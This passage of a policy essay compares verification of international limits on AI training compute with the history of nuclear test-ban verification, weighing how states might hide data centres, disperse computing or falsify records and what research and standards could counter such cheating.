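| Koopmanschap and Barten | Any facility above the treaty's limit | No such facility missed | Includes deliberate concealment |
| Parshall | A dispersed network that could train a very large model within two years | 95% chance of finding at least one site | Mainly a well-funded private group |
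| Harack and colleagues | Left to negotiators | Left to negotiators | A state that cheats whenever it can get away with it |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Scher and Thiergart, assumes an even more determined opponent, a state that might spend billions of dollars to defeat verification.

According to Parshall, the MIRI draft would require registration of clusters from about 16 Nvidia H100 chips upwards, or the equivalent in other chips, which is less than a hundredth of the scale that Baker and colleagues have in mind. In 1958, raising the threshold from 1 to 5 kt was enough to cut the proposed seismic network from about 650 stations to 170. The AI thresholds belong to different agreements, so they do not contradict each other, but someone who says that AI limits "can be verified" may be referring to either threshold.

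Baker and colleagues mention 90 percent as the confidence a monitor might need that a state is complying, whereas the 90 percent figure from 1958 referred to the share of earthquakes ruled out as possible nuclear tests.

No government has adopted any of these standards, so nobody can yet have moved the goalposts in the sense used for the test ban. The situation is closer to July 1958, when scientists began designing a control system before anyone in authority had told them what it had to detect. Harack and colleagues state that choosing a standard is a political decision and that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable.

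### What anyone has tried

There has been little testing so far. The UK's AI Security Institute has run a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy tools. They used Confidential Computing, a chip feature that lets two parties run an agreed program on secret data without showing the data to each other. The pilot showed that a willing company could undergo a confidential safety test, but not what would happen if a company tried to cheat. Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could defeat current versions of the technology.

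Amodo reports that it is building a pilot on one rack of Nvidia chips. Devices on the network record the traffic so that a checker can repeat some of the declared calculations and see whether the results match. Lucid Computing, a start-up, is running a testbed in which a government-funded team tries to break the verification system and publishes the results, including failures. The company's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* also describes a plan to put a complete system in a working data centre and pay a competent team to attack it. These are the developers' own accounts of unfinished work. Even if a test on one rack succeeded, the results would have to be extrapolated a long way to a site with thousands of chips, much as results from Project Cowboy's charges of less than a ton had to be extrapolated to nuclear tests.

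Researchers have made more progress in counting chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, traced about 78 percent of the world's advanced AI chips (15.7 million of 20.2 million) to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings that house only 15 percent. The project looked only for large sites and used public sources, so governments with intelligence agencies could presumably do better.

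### Three evasions compared with decoupling

Sceptics of AI agreements mainly worry about hidden data centres, computing spread over many small sites, and false records. The table's comparison with decoupling is an inference from the two sets of evidence.

| Method | Cost to the cheat | Tested effect | Size limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupling | A cavity whose volume grows with the yield | Signal about 70 times weaker at 0.38 kt; 12–15 times weaker at 8–10 kt in an overloaded cavity | Impractical above 10 kt, most experts agree |
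| Hidden data centre | Rough estimates | No public test of deliberate hiding | Satellites reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 chips |
| Dispersed computing | Extra computation, of uncertain size for the largest models | Simulations for the largest models | The supply of untracked chips |
| False records | Unknown | Tests have only begun | None established |

Hidden data centres are the closest match to decoupled tests, because in both cases larger ones are harder to conceal. Parshall estimates that training one very large model at a single site within two years would take about 20,000 H100 chips and 32 megawatts, well above the smallest size satellites can reliably find. Claims that such a site could be hidden resemble Albert Latter's claim that a 100 kt explosion could be muffled, because the calculation may be sound but the construction would be hard to hide.

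Panofsky's panel asked whether a cheat would find nuclear tests behind the moon worth the trouble, and the same question applies to more exotic hiding places for data centres. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that data centres under the sea could support very large training runs, but only under demanding conditions.

Dispersed computing is harder to monitor because each site can be small, and the number of sites to check rises steeply as their size falls, just as earthquakes are more numerous at lower magnitudes. In the United States, about fifty industrial sites draw as much power as Parshall's 20,000-chip data centre, but about 943,000 commercial buildings use more than 25 kilowatts on average, roughly what 16 chips need. Most of those buildings use much less power at night, while chips used for training run around the clock, so monitors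 could rule out many of the buildings without a visit.

Some practical evidence supports this approach. In British Columbia, the power company compared the electricity entering local lines with the amount its meters recorded, and used the difference to find cannabis farms that were stealing power. Parshall estimates that each farm used about as much electricity as 16 chips, and reports that the company cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

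Monitors would have to visit sites to find chips concealed behind the normal power use of another business. Parshall calculates that in many scenarios this would take about 30,000 inspections a year, roughly as many as US workplace-safety inspectors carry out. A government could do that on its own territory, but it is hard to imagine one admitting foreign inspectors on that scale when Khrushchev refused seven visits a year. A cheating state could also falsify its power companies' data. Western scientists had the same worry about Soviet seismographs in 1958.

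MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that a combination of methods, including surprise inspections, would make a secret network "highly unlikely" to survive. One discovered site might lead inspectors to the rest, which has no equivalent in decoupling. But this is a judgement by supporters of a treaty, and nobody has tested it against a state.

False records are the least understood problem. Baker and colleagues think cheats could probably get around both the chip features and the external devices until much more research is done, though they outline plausible solutions to every problem they identified. Confidence in the records has to come from attempts to forge them, because physics doesn't limit how wrong a record can be in the way it limits how far a cavity can weaken a seismic signal.

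### The sceptics' best case

The strongest objection, whatever the method of evasion, is that a cheat will target the weakest of the four checks, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose monitors have a 95 percent chance of catching undeclared work in a known data centre but only a 30 percent chance of finding a hidden one. The cheat will then build a hidden one, so the system's chance of catching the violation is about 30 percent, however good its other checks are.

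Koopmanschap and Barten think finding hidden chips is the weak point of verification. They expect controls on known data centres and new chips to remain workable as the treaty limit falls, but they expect the search for existing hidden chips to become intractable. Small sites are harder to find because they look like ordinary buildings, employ fewer people and leave fewer public records. Hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions, have no known owner. A project with Parshall's figure of 20,000 chips would use only about 0.1 percent of the world total, so an inventory that missed 1 percent could miss enough chips for ten such projects.

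The best reply is that chip production is easy to watch, because only a few companies make the most advanced chips, their memory and the machines needed to manufacture them. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if monitors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement began. Harack and colleagues add that every chip accounted for reduces the largest possible secret project. AI monitors would therefore have an advantage over seismologists. A good chip inventory would limit how much secret computing an accuser could suppose, whereas an accuser can explain a missing seismic signal by supposing a cavity that muffled the explosion better. At present, that limit is too high to help much.

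*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises a different objection. Nuclear verification uses physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, but nobody has a comparable way to detect that an AI system will cause harm before it does. This is a serious problem for a treaty that bans "dangerous" models. It matters less for one that limits computing, since chips and electricity are physical too. The test ban also prohibited something measurable, explosions, and left aside the harder question of which weapons were dangerous. Governments would still have to decide whether a limit on computing reduced the danger, which Baker and colleagues treat as a separate, unsolved problem.

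The objection also makes nuclear verification sound more settled than it was, as the American and Soviet disagreement over the Hardtack II records showed.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A foreign station can record the waves from a coupled nuclear explosion whether or not the tester cooperates, but training an AI model produces no such signal. The nearest equivalent is a data centre's appearance from above. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one independent source among several. The images can reveal a large building and its cooling equipment but not what the chips inside are calculating, so in seismic terms they allow detection without identification.

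Electricity use may help identify what kind of work a data centre is doing. In 2025 Harack and colleagues wrote that even detailed power data could not do this reliably, but Parshall reports a more recent finding, by Kimpson and colleagues, that training and inference produce different rhythms of power use. A state trying to cheat might disguise the rhythm, however, and would probably control the meter.

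Harack and colleagues therefore conclude that countries cannot reliably verify rules on AI from outside and would need devices inside each other's data centres. These devices would be closer to the CORRTEX cable than to distant seismology. Like CORRTEX, a device attached to declared chips cannot detect secret activity elsewhere, and AI has no equivalent of the worldwide seismic network to detect it.

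The second difference is that the amount of computing needed for a given ability keeps falling. Parshall uses two rates of improvement in training methods: a threefold gain each year, which is the current pace, and 50 percent a year under a strict international agreement. Suppose a model takes 10,000 chips to train today. The number needed to train an equally capable one in the same time would fall as follows:

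| Years from now | Methods improve 50% a year | Methods improve threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 6,700 | 3,300 |
| 2 | 4,400 | 1,100 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 370 |

At the faster rate, a project just large enough for satellites to find today could be done within a year or two on a scale far too small for them to find. The yield needed for a nuclear test did not fall this way. If it had, a test that needed 5 kt in 1958 would have needed less than 0.2 kt by 1961.

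This makes it harder to say who is unfairly changing the requirements. Under a treaty with a fixed limit of 10,000 chips, countries could legally train more capable models every year. A government that asked for a lower limit might be trying to preserve the treaty's original purpose, even though monitors would then have to find smaller violations. Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could keep a given ability out of reach forever. They see verification as a way to oversee the most advanced models while governments prepare defences, and suggest that limits on chip production could give governments more time if necessary.

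Secrecy is a problem in both fields, but AI involves more secrets, and more parties own them. The Soviet Union feared that inspectors would discover its military weakness. An AI inspector might also learn how a private company trains its most valuable product. Daley thinks better analysis could make this worse, because the same tools that detect a forbidden run can extract secrets from apparently harmless data, including data collected years earlier. A country that fears this will share less, and its rival will become more uncertain and demand more access.

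Designers can sometimes break this cycle by measuring only what the treaty requires. Fist gives the example of an X-ray scanner that American inspectors used at a Soviet missile factory. It showed whether a missile had the banned width without revealing other details of its design. Confidential Computing is an attempt to do the same for AI, but Daley considers it unproven against a hostile state.

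A cheat may also need to succeed only once. Countries generally needed several nuclear tests to develop an advanced weapon, and each test was another chance to catch them. A single secret training run could produce a finished model that its owner could copy immediately. Daley concludes that monitors have to detect the run while it is under way. But they would have weeks or months to do so, whereas a nuclear explosion is over in an instant.

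Finally, AI is changing faster than weapons did. Project Vela took nearly three years to give American negotiators adequate technical information. Harack and colleagues think data centre verification could be ready within a few years if serious work began. That would be quick for arms control, but training methods could improve ninefold in the first two of those years.

### The case for research now and standards in advance

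Almost everyone in this field wants more research. Baker and colleagues list the unsolved engineering problems and call for funding, pilot projects and teams that try to defeat each proposed system. Janet Egan, a security researcher interviewed with Fist, wants the tools to be ready before governments agree on what to limit. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by a group that includes Chinese, American and British researchers, recommends research that both countries can trust and notes that the available methods vary in maturity.

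The field of AI verification is still small. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop where about 40 people from companies, universities and non-profits met to plan verification methods for future agreements. Vela, by contrast, had a government budget of tens of millions of 1960s dollars within two years.

An AI verification programme could also make progress faster than Vela did. Seismologists had to wait for nuclear explosions and often did not know the true yields. AI researchers can repeat an experiment many times, and the people running the chips know what they calculated. One team could try to hide a training run while another tries to find it, and the researchers could then check the second team's findings against what the chips actually ran. The United States left decoupling untested at higher yields for decades, and there is less excuse for leaving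 a suspected way of evading an AI agreement untested for that long.

Even with better tools, governments would still have to decide how much verification is enough. Egan is right that research should not wait for a treaty, but unless someone states a standard before the results arrive, opponents can call any result inadequate and supporters can call it good enough. Daley proposes that the parties agree in advance on the threats a system must withstand, then test it with disclosed funding, independent replication and published margins of error. A panel that both sides trust could keep the details of successful evasions secret and release only its conclusions. Daley hopes this will make it harder to start a new technical controversy each time an agreement is close.

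The test-ban record suggests that governments setting such a standard would need to specify the smallest violation that matters, the required chance of detecting it, how quickly monitors must do so, and which evasion methods count. They would also need a rule for changing the standard. The rule could allow a lower limit when training methods improve by a measured amount, so that lowering it did not look like bad faith. It could also require critics who raise a new evasion method to specify its scale and likely cost, and then require a test. The 1959 decoupling theory would have met the first part of that requirement for small explosions, but the 1999 claim about 70 kt would have failed the requirement.

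There are good arguments against settling too much in advance. A government might commit itself to a standard that turned out to be too weak, and would then have to choose between protecting its security and keeping its commitment. Some dangerous methods of evasion may be too risky to test or too secret to discuss. Critics could also use testing to delay an agreement, since they can always ask for one more experiment. Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used in the CTBT's monitoring system. He sees it as evidence that scientists can do useful joint work before a treaty exists, but wants much shorter cycles for AI.

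An early standard would be most useful if officials with the power to accept an agreement approved the standard, which did not happen in 1958. Officials may not want to approve one. Daley points out that a country that expects its lead in AI to become permanent would have little reason to accept monitoring, however well it worked.
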